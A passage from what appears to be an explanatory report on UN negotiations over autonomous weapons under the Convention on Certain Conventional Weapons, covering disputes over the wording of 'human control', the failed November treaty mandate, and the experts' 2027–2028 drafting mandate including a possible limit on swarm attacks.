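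Greece preferred the earlier phrase, "human judgment and control", but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a third UN transcript. Russia wanted to let each state decide the specific forms and methods of human control. Under that approach, one army could require a person to assess every target while another relied on a single order for 300 drones, and both could say that a human was in control.

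The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In November, those states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on the weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

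The states instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The experts could use that time to set a limit on how many attacks a swarm may make under one order. The December draft proposed such a limit without giving a number.
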